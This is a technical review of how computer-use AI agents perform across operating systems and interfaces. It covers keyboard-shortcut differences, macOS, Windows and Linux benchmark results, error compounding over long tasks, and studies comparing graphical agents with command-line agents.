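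A safer design would give the model actions such as "save", "copy" and "interrupt", and let the harness choose the keys for the system and the application in focus. Someone would have to write and maintain the list of actions and their keys, and it would never cover every command in every program.

Menus avoid the problem for many commands, because "Save" in the File menu works whichever keys the system uses. Mac menus also show the shortcut next to each command, so an agent that opens the File menu once can read the right keys and use them for the rest of the run. But menus take more actions and depend on accurate clicks. In one of Fu and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.4 needed five attempts to hit a small switch in the Reminders app, with coordinates that differed by only one to six pixels.

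Giving up shortcuts altogether would also slow agents down. Aggarwal and colleagues compare two successful runs by GPT-6 Astra on a task to clean up film titles in LibreOffice Calc. The agent took 97.4 seconds when it entered separate formulas for successive rows, and 40.3 seconds when it selected the whole range and filled it with one formula using Alt+Enter.

Whatever method the agent uses, it can check the effect before it continues, as VLAA-GUI's rules require. Copying is harder to check than saving because it usually changes nothing on the screen. To check a copy, the agent has to paste the text somewhere or read the clipboard with a command.

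With a fast harness, the agent may have to wait before checking whether a shortcut worked. Aggarwal and colleagues built one that returns a screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds of an action, compared with the usual two to three seconds. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a Save As dialog box, but the first screenshot didn't show it. The box appeared in the next screenshot, which the agent requested 5.8 seconds later without acting in between. An agent that took the first screenshot as proof of failure might have tried a different shortcut and typed it into the newly opened box.

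A check also helps only if the agent changes its approach after a failure. In one MacAgentBench run, Qwen3-VL-32B entered the same search command 40 times in a row because it couldn't tell from the screenshots that the terminal window wasn't in focus. If a shortcut has no effect after a reasonable wait, the agent should check which window is in focus and then try the menu.

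## How performance changes on another operating system

Agents usually do worse on a Mac or on Windows than on Linux, where developers have done much of their testing. The keyboard shortcuts differ between systems, but so does the look of the menus, windows and programs, and most comparisons also use different tasks on each system.

### OSWorld tasks on a Mac

*MacArena* (Muryn, Shamrai and colleagues, 2026) came close to changing only the operating system. It moved 221 OSWorld tasks to macOS and added 151 tasks from an older Mac benchmark and 49 new ones. The 421 tasks cover 50 applications and run in virtual machines on Apple processors. Four graphical agents each attempted the tasks twice, with up to 15 steps per task.

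All four scored lower on the ported tasks than in their published OSWorld results:

| Agent | OSWorld on Linux | Ported tasks on macOS | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 26.0% | 16.74% | −9.26 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 24.5% | 21.27% | −3.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 26.2% | 16.36% | −9.84 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 17.0% | 9.95% | −7.05 |

Muryn and colleagues attribute the drops to differences in the applications' appearance, keyboard shortcuts, window management and system behaviour. They did not measure these causes separately.

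The Linux scores are official OSWorld results with the same 15-step limit, according to Papernotes' *MacArena*, a third-party summary of the paper. The researchers therefore did not rerun the agents on Linux with their own harness, so a difference in method, such as the prompt or screenshot size, could account for part of the drop.

The scores may also cover different tasks, because official OSWorld scores normally cover the whole benchmark, while MacArena uses a selection. For example, MacArena's results for the ported tasks have no category for presentations, although OSWorld includes such tasks. If the selection is harder than the full set, agents would score lower on it even on Linux.

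The step limit for the two Qwen models is also uncertain. *OS-Symphony* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists OSWorld scores for a larger model from the same family, from runs that allowed 50 steps. If the smaller models' Linux scores also came from 50-step runs, their Mac runs allowed less than a third as many steps. That could matter a great deal, since some models' OSWorld scores depend heavily on the step limit.

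The UI-TARS drop amounts to only about seven tasks out of 221, which could be chance. The drop for OpenAI's agent was about 20 tasks. The Mac is probably harder for that agent, but the comparison can't show how much harder.

### Different tasks on the same Mac

The agents' ranking also depended on where the tasks came from:

| Agent | Ported from OSWorld (221) | From macOSWorld (151) | New Mac tasks (49) | All 421 |
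|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 16.74% | 52.32% | 36.73% | 31.83% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 21.27% | 24.50% | 10.20% | 21.14% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 16.36% | 39.74% | 12.24% | 24.23% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 9.95% | 15.89% | 4.08% | 11.40% |

UI-TARS beat OpenAI's agent by 4.5 points on the ported tasks but trailed it by 26.5 points on the new ones. It passed five of the new tasks, while OpenAI's agent passed 18. Muryn and colleagues conclude that a high score on an existing benchmark can reflect familiarity with the type of task it contains. UI-TARS may have trained on examples that resemble OSWorld, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

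Shortcuts don't readily explain the reversal, because Command+S saves a file in all three groups of tasks. OpenAI's agent scored from 17% to 52% depending on the group, even though the operating system was the same. The choice of tasks changed its score by far more than the 9 points it appeared to lose by moving from Linux.

### macOSWorld and later scores

*macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, June 2025), the older benchmark, has 202 tasks for 30 applications, 28 of which are exclusive to the Mac. Agents could use up to 15 screenshots or 30 turns of dialogue. On the main set of English tasks, Anthropic's computer-use agent completed 44.4% and OpenAI's 33.3%. The general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o completed 22.8% and 8.8%. Two small open models, ShowUI and an early version of UI-TARS, completed 1.2% and 0%.

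The researchers traced the failures to several causes, none of which was a wrong shortcut:

- UI-TARS often had the right plan but poor grounding. In 16 tasks it knew how to open the settings, but it succeeded only twice and clicked "Recent Items" by mistake three times.
- ShowUI planned badly. In one run it tried to open the settings by scrolling on the desktop.
- The commercial agents wasted steps by repeatedly retrying simple operations, such as renaming a folder. Even in successful runs, Anthropic's agent averaged 19.85 steps and OpenAI's 15.95, compared with 7.51 for a person.

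They also tested the agents in other languages. The operating system and modifier keys stayed the same, but the score of Anthropic's agent fell from 44.4% to 31.6% when both the Mac's interface and the instructions were in Arabic. The Arabic layout is mirrored, and the agent sometimes clicked where a button would have been in English.

Newer models do much better on some Mac tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that a graphical agent scored 69.2% on MacAgentBench's 676 tasks. In *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), GPT-5.4, which could also run commands, completed 24 or 25 of 28 Mac tasks that require the graphical interface, depending on the software that connected it to the desktop. Neither result has a matching Linux score, so it is unclear whether the gap between Mac and Linux performance has closed.

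### Newer models on three desktop systems

Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, tested newer models on several systems with one general method. Each desktop system has 48 tasks. All the agents were graphical and had up to 300 steps per task. These are some of the results:

| | Linux | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 54.2% |
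| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 58.3% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5% | 22.9% | 16.7% |
| People | 74.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% |

The three strongest models beat people on Linux but fell well behind them on macOS. They also trailed people on Windows by about 12 to 20 points, even though most of the familiar Control shortcuts still work there. Their drop from Linux to Windows is 58% to 73% of their drop from Linux to macOS. If unfamiliar modifier keys were the main problem, their Windows scores should have been closer to their Linux scores.

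Scores fell again from Windows to macOS, by eight tasks for GPT-6 Astra, four for Claude Opus 5.5 and nine for Gemini 4 Argon. Shortcuts from the wrong operating system could account for some of the drop, but the tasks also differ between systems. Shen and colleagues wrote 18 applications of their own, including a shop and a bank, and used them in two of the Linux tasks, 33 of the Windows tasks and 27 of the Mac tasks. These applications aren't necessarily harder to use, since all 48 of the benchmark's web tasks use them and GPT-6 Astra passed 87.5% of those. But the Linux tasks mostly use well-known programs that the models may have seen often in training.

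The researchers tried to make the tasks equally difficult across operating systems by comparing the number of steps a person would need. People still took the most steps on macOS, an average of 89, although they finished fastest there. A longer series of actions gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Only the Windows prompt forbade opening a terminal window, so agents may have failed some tasks there that they might otherwise have solved with commands.

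The Mac prompt included an instruction not to press Command+Q, which identified the system and gave an example of its modifier key. This should have made wrong shortcuts less likely than under a prompt that didn't identify the system. Shen and colleagues list incorrect use of a system's shortcuts as a type of failure, but they group it with typing in the wrong field and give no counts.

The same models did even worse on iPhones, scoring 33.3%, 41.7% and 18.8%. Their available actions there included taps and drags but no keyboard shortcuts. Phones differ from desktops in many other ways, but the result shows that an agent can score much lower on a new system without using any wrong shortcuts.

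Earlier results fit the shortcut explanation better. The framework in *OS-Symphony* scored 65.8% on OSWorld, which runs on Linux, 63.5% on Windows Agent Arena, and only 46.0% on MacOSArena. The large drop came on macOS, whose modifier keys differ from those on Linux and Windows. But these are three separate benchmarks, and their tasks may differ in difficulty.

Epoch AI thinks OSWorld's use of Linux is probably not a major issue. It argues that OSWorld scores could even understate what agents can do on more popular operating systems, if developers concentrate on those. OS-Omni's results suggest the opposite, although differences between its tasks make the size of the gap uncertain.

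### Moving between Linux and Windows in the terminal

Command-line agents face a similar problem, because commands, file paths and escaping rules (how special characters are marked) differ between systems. Linux agents usually work in the Bash shell, while Windows agents often use PowerShell. Unlike a shortcut that does nothing, typing the Linux search command `grep` in PowerShell on a machine that doesn't have it produces an error message that the command isn't recognised, so the agent can look for the Windows equivalent.

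Some mistakes in a terminal also produce no error message. Windows separates folder names with backslashes, but Bash treats a backslash as an escape character. If an agent in Bash tries to write to `C:\temp\log.txt` without quotation marks, the shell drops the backslashes and successfully creates a file named `C:templog.txt` in the current folder.

In *OS-BENCH*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can adapt software between Linux and Windows. They ran existing projects' tests on both systems to find code that only one system used, then removed that code and asked an agent to restore the missing behaviour. The benchmark has 140 such tasks from 111 projects. Linux is the target system in 91 tasks and Windows in 49. The agent's changes must pass the tests on the target system without breaking the software on the other.

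The best result was 26.4% on the Linux tasks, for Claude Opus 4.8 with the harness OpenHands. On the Windows tasks it was 20.4%, for GPT-5.6 Sol with Win-agent. The closest match between harnesses is SWE-agent on Linux and Win-agent on Windows, which have similar tools apart from the shell:

| Model | Linux tasks: target tests only | Linux tasks: both systems | Windows tasks: target tests only | Windows tasks: both systems |
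|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.3% | 18.7% | 26.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.8% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44.0% | 20.9% | 22.4% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.6% | 20.9% | 8.2% | 4.1% |

All four models passed the target system's tests less often on Windows. Jin and colleagues caution that the two directions use different tasks as well as different harnesses. The scores also measure the agents' code, not how often they typed a command for the wrong shell. File paths don't stand out as the main cause of failure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 26 of the 32 Windows tasks that involved paths, but it also failed at least 70% of the tasks in every other category.

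With the harness Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the Linux tests on 50 Linux tasks, but only 22 of those solutions also passed on Windows. The agent was working on a Linux machine, so it had no Windows error messages to learn from. It also missed problems that it could have found on Linux. The researchers examined 35 runs that had failed the Linux tests, and in 19 of them the agent's own checks had left out some required tests or build settings.

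### An experiment to isolate the shortcuts

None of these comparisons shows how much of an agent's losses comes from shortcuts. The Windows, iPhone and Arabic results suggest that other differences matter a great deal, but they don't rule out a large effect from shortcuts, especially for a model that habitually presses Control on a Mac.

A direct test would change only the key bindings on the Mac and keep the applications and tasks the same. Agents would attempt the tasks with the normal Mac shortcuts, and again with the Control versions added, so that both Command+S and Control+S save a file. The added shortcuts wouldn't hurt an agent that already uses the right keys, and an agent that presses Control would no longer fail for that reason. The researchers would have to leave some existing Control shortcuts unchanged, such as Control+C in a terminal.

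They would also run the same tasks on Linux with the same harness and step budget, using programs available on both systems, such as LibreOffice and VS Code. Let $S_L$ be the success rate on Linux, $S_M$ the rate on the normal Mac, and $S_B$ the rate on the Mac that accepts both sets of shortcuts. The share of the loss that comes from wrong modifier keys is then

$$\frac{S_B - S_M}{S_L - S_M}.$$

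If an agent scored 70% on Linux, 55% on a normal Mac and 59% on a Mac that accepted both Linux and Mac shortcuts, wrong modifier keys would account for 4 of the 15 percentage points lost, or about 27%.

The experiment would need many runs because agents often get different results on the same task. Suppose a quarter of 221 tasks change between success and failure from one run to the next under identical conditions. With one run per condition, the estimated effect of the shortcuts would have a margin of error of about 7 points, too wide to detect a 4-point gain. Ten runs per condition would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

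The researchers should also record every key press. If the extra successes came mainly in runs where the agent pressed a Control shortcut, that would be stronger evidence that the new key bindings caused the improvement.

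## Why a command can be more dependable than a series of clicks

An agent that saves or copies a file by command needs no keyboard shortcut, so it can't press the wrong one. A command can also replace a long series of clicks, identify its target by an exact name and return its result as text. These advantages don't always hold. A program may offer the same operation in two clicks, and a badly written command can damage many files at once.

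### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, errors on different steps are independent, and a single error ruins the run. An agent then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

If each action succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.98$, a sequence of thirty clicks succeeds about 55% of the time and a sequence of three commands about 94%. For the thirty clicks to match the three commands, each click would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

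One command often replaces many clicks and leaves more room for mistakes than a single click, but the comparison treats the two as equally easy to get right. If each command succeeded only 82% of the time, three commands would be no more reliable than the thirty clicks.

The number of steps saved also varies. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared graphical and command-line agents on Android phones. To delete one video, a graphical agent took seven steps through the Files app. A command-line agent took three, listing the folder before and after deleting the file. On the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, however, their most successful command-line agent averaged 15.2 steps per task, and the best graphical agent they ran averaged 15.5. Reference solutions for the tasks that commands can solve averaged only 3.7 steps. The command-line agent probably spent many of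 its extra steps finding out where the phone keeps its data.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Real agents can recover from mistakes. A click that opens the wrong menu usually adds a step or two rather than making the whole run fail. Errors also cluster, because one mistake leaves the agent in a situation where another is more likely.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this clustering in runs where every step was labeled correct or incorrect. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for command-line agents, 5.3% of steps were wrong after a correct step, but 58.1% were wrong after a wrong one. If these two rates held throughout a long run, about 11% of all steps would be wrong. If errors were independent at that rate, only 3% of thirty-step runs would be free of mistakes, compared with about 20% under the measured clustering.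 The other runs are harder to rescue than the formula suggests when it treats errors as independent, since a wrong step usually leads to another.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the independence assumption in *APIFlow-Bench*. They gave 19 models chains of up to 20 subtasks that involve calling web services, then compared the results with how the models did on each subtask separately. Multiplying the separate success rates predicted that the models would pass 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains. They passed 74.4%, excluding two groups of chains that had many versions no model could pass.

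Part of this gap arises because the grading checks only the last subtask and the earlier results it depends on. The rest probably reflects real ability, because a model that handles the early parts of a workflow tends to handle the later parts too. Wan and colleagues did not measure how much each factor contributes.

Failure can also make runs longer. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Comparing short and long runs will therefore make length look more harmful than it is. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the formula as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. It finds that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

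### The time each decision takes

Fewer steps also save time. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed the framework Agent S2 with GPT-4.1 on 37 OSWorld tasks. Model calls for planning the next step or reflecting on the last one took 75–94% of the time, depending on the application. Finding coordinates took 3–6%, and carrying out the actions took about 1–2%. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because each new prompt included the history of the run.

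A command saves time mainly by reducing the number of decisions, and a harness can get some of the same saving in a graphical interface by having the agent plan several actions from one screenshot. When the researchers wrote out how a person would do each task, the spreadsheet tasks took an average of 13.6 actions. Those actions fell into an average of 5.9 groups, each of which an agent could plan from a single screenshot. The leading agents of the time took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, so better planning would also have saved time. These measurements are from 2025, and current models may divide their time differently.

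### Renaming forty files

Suppose a folder contains forty scanned invoices, `scan_01.pdf` to `scan_40.pdf`, and an older file called `invoice_07.pdf`. The user wants the agent to replace "scan" with "invoice" in every name and hasn't noticed that one of the new names is taken.

A graphical agent can rename the files one at a time by clicking each name, pressing the rename key, typing the new name and pressing Enter, which takes 160 actions. The file manager may re-sort the list after each change, so a click based on an older screenshot can land on a different file.

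Some file managers, including the Mac's Finder, can also rename several files at once. The agent selects all the files, opens the rename dialog, fills in the old and new text and confirms.

A command-line agent on Linux could use these three commands:

```
ls
for f in scan_*.pdf; do mv -n -- "$f" "invoice_${f#scan_}"; done
ls
```

The first line lists the files. The second renames each file whose name starts with `scan_`, replacing that prefix with `invoice_`. The third lists the files again.

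| Method | Actions | Chance of no error at 98% per action | Where it can go wrong | Check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, one file at a time | 160 | 4% | Wrong row, typing error, a file missed further down the list | Scroll through all 41 names |
| Screen, rename dialog | About 7 | 87% | Wrong selection, text in the wrong field | Scroll through all 41 names |
| Commands | 3 | 94% | Wrong folder, a pattern that misses `Scan_12.PDF`, an overwritten file | Read the second list and count the files |

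Most of the improvement comes from handling all the files in one operation, which the rename dialog also does. If the program has such a dialog and the agent finds it, the terminal's remaining advantage is small.

The name that is already taken is a greater danger in the terminal. A file manager normally warns the agent, but `mv`, the program that renames files, can replace the older invoice without a warning, leaving 40 files in the folder instead of 41. The `-n` in the command stops `mv` from overwriting anything, so it skips `scan_07.pdf`, sometimes without an error message. The second list shows that this file still has its old name, and the agent should then ask the user what to do.

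The terminal has a larger advantage when the agent must also select or combine items. Gu and colleagues wrote 45 phone tasks of kinds poorly suited to touchscreens. Command-line agents led graphical agents by about 30 percentage points on bulk operations, such as deleting every file of one type. They led by about 41 points on filtering by several conditions and about 52 on totals and rankings. A graphical agent can delete many files by tapping repeatedly, but an app may have no screen that ranks a month's expenses by category.

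The command-line agents also ran on stronger models, which probably explains some of their lead. On a desktop computer the difference may be smaller, because spreadsheet programs have built-in filters and summary tables.

### Exact names and screen positions

A command can identify a file by name wherever the file's window is, while a click relies on screen coordinates that are correct only while the layout stays the same. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists other things that can change the effect of a click, including which window is in focus, a passing notification and application state that the screen doesn't show.

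The advantage of commands shrinks as models get better at locating controls on the screen. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) report in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* that graphical agents two years ago needed numbered labels on the screen or a separate model to find their targets, whereas today's models write click coordinates as ordinary text. They gave Gemini Flash models the same operations either as on-screen controls or as text calls. The four tasks included finding a way through a 3D building and marking moving objects in a video. Scores for the two interfaces were within four points of each other on every task, and the on-screen controls scored higher on two. These tasks are very different from office work, and the researchers built both interfaces for them, so the result may not apply to an ordinary shell and word processor.

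Commands can also go wrong, because a space or quotation mark in a file name can change a command's meaning unless the agent escapes that character correctly. When Gu and colleagues added four tools that handle such details, GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate on AndroidWorld rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. The tools made little difference to the other models.

### Feedback in text

When a command finishes, it returns an exit code, a number that is normally 0 for success. A failed command usually also prints an error message. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes this feedback as cleaner than a screenshot, but warns that commands have more serious effects and are harder to reverse. An agent can also read a saved file directly instead of inferring from the screen whether the save worked.

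But an exit code of 0 means only that the program ran without detecting an error. A search-and-replace command that finds nothing to replace often returns 0. The renaming loop above returns the exit code of the last rename, so it can report success even if an earlier rename failed.

Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that text feedback helps most when something tests the outcome. After a first mistake, software-engineering agents still solved 72% of their tasks, while agents on Terminal-Bench solved only 19%, although both worked in text. The researchers attribute the difference to the tests and detailed error reports in software projects, which catch mistakes the agent overlooks. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

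In Gu and colleagues' analysis of failed phone runs, command-line agents more often checked their work poorly, while graphical agents more often repeated steps or stopped too early.

### Practice with code

Models may also be better at commands because their training data includes so much code and so many shell sessions. The evidence is indirect, since none of these studies measured what was in that data.

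Gu and colleagues found that coding agents with no special training for phones did about as well as graphical agents trained on phone tasks. That fits the explanation, but the coding agents used large commercial models, while the graphical agents used much smaller open ones. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute the recent progress of graphical agents to training on automatically labelled screenshots and in practice environments. If they are right, developers can make up for a lack of screen experience with such training, and this advantage of the terminal should shrink.

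### Menus and human memory

Wang, Li and Chen (2026, first released in October 2025) argue in *From Imperative to Declarative* that graphical interfaces rely on things people do well and language models do badly. People forget exact command names but recognise the right item when they see it, so menus offer a few choices at a time. People can also look and adjust several times a second, which makes it easy to drag a scroll bar into place. A model can hold thousands of control names in its input and write exact commands, but its vision is weaker, and the researchers estimate that each look at the screen takes it 10 seconds to two minutes.

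One test of the argument used a layer between the model and Microsoft Office on Windows. A program first clicks through each application and records which control leads to which. The model then names the control it needs, and the layer does the clicking. To make the background of every slide blue, a graphical agent clicks "Design", "Format Background", "Solid fill", "Fill Color", "Blue" and "Apply to All". With the layer, the model names only "Blue" and "Apply to All".

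The researchers ran GPT-5 three times on each of 27 Office tasks:

| | Success rate | Average steps in successful runs | Average time in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 44.4% | 8.16 | 392 seconds |
| Screen, with the map of controls as text | 42.0% | 8.41 | 353 seconds |
| Screen and layer | 74.1% | 4.61 | 239 seconds |

The map alone didn't help GPT-5, so its main difficulty was carrying out navigation. In the screen-only condition, 21 of the 45 failures came from trouble finding and reaching controls or making complex movements such as dragging. With the layer, failures fell to 21, and 17 of those came from misunderstanding the task or what a control does.

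The layer still operates the graphical program, so the experiment doesn't test the terminal. It also can't separate the benefit of taking fewer steps from the benefit of relying less on vision. Setting up each application took about a day and a half of manual work, and the layer can't handle freehand drawing or precise positioning. Newer models also interpret images better than GPT-5, which would weaken the argument for relying less on vision.

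### What the terminal offers the user

An agent's interface also affects the person supervising it. In a workshop paper from March 2026, De Masi (2026), in *Terminal Is All You Need*, explains the popularity of terminal-based coding agents by three properties:

- Models and terminals both work in text, so the agent doesn't have to translate between what it sees and what it does.
- The user can read the agent's explanations, commands and results in one continuous record, and can approve a command before it runs.
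- The user can make requests in ordinary language and no longer has to remember commands.

De Masi says a graphical interface could have these properties too if its designers added action logs, visible plans and points where the user can step in.

The paper relies on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Its examples come mainly from software development, where the work is text, and De Masi acknowledges that visual and spatial tasks need more than a terminal. The paper cites the best OSWorld score from 2024 as evidence that graphical agents struggle, but screen-only agents on Yutori's list have since far surpassed that score. The claim that commands are readable also depends on the reader. A user who doesn't know the shell could approve the renaming command above without realizing that a missing `-n` might destroy a file.

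### The case for the graphical interface

A newly opened terminal shows only a prompt, so the agent has to know which programs are installed, what they are called and which options they take. A graphical program displays much of this information. Its menus list the available operations and grey out those that don't apply. Its dialog boxes list valid choices, fill in sensible defaults and often collect information in the order the program needs it.

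An agent making a chart in a spreadsheet program, for example, selects some cells, picks a chart type from a row of pictures and sees the result at once. To make the same chart with a script, it must know the right functions, specify the data and labels itself, and render the chart to check whether the labels overlap.

The application can also keep related data consistent. A photo manager can update its catalogue when an agent renames a photo inside the program, but if the agent renames the file by command, the catalogue may still point to the old name. Many programs also have an undo function, which a command that deletes a file often lacks.

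*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) supports this case by comparing graphical and command-line agents on the same goals, starting states and final checks. Graphical agents did best where the interface laid out the workflow. Command-line agents' results depended more on whether someone had prepared reliable commands for the operations they needed. In *OpenComputer* (2026), graphical agents passed more tasks than a command-line agent even though the researchers had chosen tasks that commands could solve.

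An agent can also do some things through the screen that it can't do with commands. Gu and colleagues found no command-line solution for 13 of 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 16 of 117 tasks from a second phone benchmark. Some of these tasks required the agent to read a receipt in a photo or draw by hand. Others depended on information that an app shows only on screen, such as the total in a shopping cart.

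These advantages have limits. A menu helps only if the agent opens the right one, and a default can lead an agent to ignore what the user asked for, as when GPT-5 chose Word's preset margins. Many command-line programs can also list their options on request. Wang, Li and Chen's layer combined some strengths of both approaches, since it kept the names and arrangement of Office's controls but did not require the model to click them.

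## Experiments comparing terminal and graphical agents

Results differ on whether terminal or graphical agents work better, largely because researchers set up the comparison differently. A fair test gives both agents the same tasks, the same starting state and the same check of the final state. Task wording can also skew the comparison, since an instruction to use a certain menu helps only the graphical agent.

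Both agents should also run on the same model. Even then, they usually need different harnesses, and the harness can greatly affect the results. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that require both the screen and commands. The model passed 41.2% of them in the Claude Code harness but only 13.2% in the Codex CLI harness.

Which actions to permit is the hardest part to settle, because "commands" can mean several things. Researchers may let a command-line agent write any script, or limit it to a skill layer, which is a set of prepared commands for operating an application without its screen. They may also allow or forbid a graphical agent to open a terminal window and type commands there. Few experiments vary only the interface. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) points out that most research keeps the interface fixed and varies the agent.

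### Prepared commands against the screen

*GUI vs. CLI* (June 2026) is the most closely matched experiment. The researchers started with desktop tasks for applications that already had commands from CLI-Anything, an open-source project that makes ordinary programs usable from a terminal. They rewrote each instruction to describe only the desired result, removed tasks that made sense in only one interface, and added others to balance the set. The final 440 tasks cover 18 applications and 12 kinds of work.

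The graphical agents worked on an Ubuntu desktop and could not open a terminal, even with the mouse. The command-line agents could use the shell to find and run commands and inspect the results, but they could not change a file with a script of their own. If the skill layer had no command for a task, they had to declare the task infeasible. These rules separate the effect of the interface from that of general programming ability, but they also remove much of what makes a terminal useful.

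The best graphical agent, running GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. The two leaders therefore used different models, and the command-line agent had the newer one. For the three models that the researchers tested on both sides, the gap is much wider:

| Model | Through the screen | Through the skill layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
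| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |

Comparing the two leading agents probably understates the advantage of graphical control under these rules. The model also matters for terminal agents, since GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same commands.

### Repairing the missing commands

The researchers then asked how many of the command-line failures came from gaps in the skill layer. They had Codex compare the code of the commands with the code of the checks, item by item. The commands could reliably produce the result a check required in only 37.6% of cases. Codex wrote or repaired the remaining commands and tested them against the same checks until all passed. With the repaired commands, the agent's score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%.

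The results differ considerably by kind of work:

| Kind of work | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Original commands, GPT-5.5 | Repaired commands, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
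| Video and streaming | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Communication | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Game development | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The researchers call 69.3% an upper bound because the repairs drew on knowledge of the checks. Someone preparing commands for ordinary use doesn't know which operations future tasks will need or which details an evaluator will inspect. The graphical agent received no comparable help. The figure is an estimate of what this agent could do with a skill layer that covered everything the tests required. A stronger model, or an agent free to write scripts, might score higher.

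With complete commands, agents also left almost a third of the tasks unsolved. The web score did not change, and the document and spreadsheet scores fell by only about three tasks and two tasks, respectively. An agent still has to choose the right commands and combine them correctly. The spreadsheet score partly reflects the rules, which did not let these agents use Python scripts, often a good way to edit a spreadsheet.

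The command-line agent took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 456 for the graphical agent. Some of that difference could have come from runs that ended early because no command existed. However, after the repairs, the command-line agent completed many more tasks and its average fell to 163 seconds.

### Eighty failures on each side

The researchers randomly sampled 80 failed runs from each of the two leading agents and assigned each run one main cause. Missing or faulty commands caused 93.8% of the command-line agent's sampled failures. In one run, the agent had to relabel four objects in a file from FreeCAD, a 3D design program. Its command tried to read the file in the wrong format and crashed. The agent found no alternative and declared the task infeasible.

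Other command-line failures came from defaults that a graphical program fills in. One task was to add a sphere to a FreeCAD document and change its label to "Planet". FreeCAD's graphical interface would have given the object the internal name "Sphere" and the visible label "Planet". The command-line agent used "Planet" for both, so the check failed because no object had the internal name "Sphere". The instruction did not mention an internal name. A check based on what the graphical program normally produces can favour graphical agents, even when it is applied to both kinds of agent.

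In 61.3% of its failures, the graphical agent carried out a procedure incorrectly, by doing things in the wrong order, missing a confirmation or stopping too early. In the other 38.7%, it could not find the right menu or control. In one run, the agent correctly placed three labels on a recording in the sound editor Audacity and opened an export dialog, but then missed a step and signalled that the task was complete when the exported file did not exist.

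On a few tasks, every agent of one type passed and every agent of the other type failed. One such task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system, with 12 labelled shapes in total and two connecting lines. All the command-line agents passed, while all the graphical agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. A diagram file is mainly a list of shapes and the links between them, so the command-line agents could add a page, a shape or a connection directly.

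The opposite happened with a task to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity. Every graphical agent passed by using the program's label feature, while every command-line agent failed because the commands did not reliably write labels into the project file. After the repairs, the command-line agent's score on audio tasks nearly doubled and overtook the graphical agent's, so the original weakness came mostly from the commands.

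The researchers also tried to help the graphical agent by adding the menu paths, confirmations and order of steps to the instructions for 176 tasks. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task, while its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. Not knowing the procedure evidently slowed the agent, but few failures had that cause alone. The agent still had to find each control on the screen, keep track of its progress and get through a long series of actions without a serious mistake.

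### When the agent can also write scripts

*OpenComputer*, from May 2026, gave its command-line agent more freedom. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, could use CLI-Anything's commands, ordinary shell commands and Python scripts. The benchmark has 1,000 desktop tasks, but for this comparison the researchers removed the applications that don't suit a terminal, which left 343 tasks in 14 applications.

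| Interface | Model | Success rate | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 288 seconds |
| Screen | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 622 seconds |
| Commands and scripts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.2% | 141 seconds |

With the same model, the graphical agent passed about 20 more tasks but took more than four times as long. Sonnet therefore scored about 6 points lower with commands here, compared with 24 points lower in *GUI vs. CLI*. The freedom to write scripts probably explains much of the difference between the two gaps. But the tasks also differ, and the researchers had already removed the applications least suited to commands.

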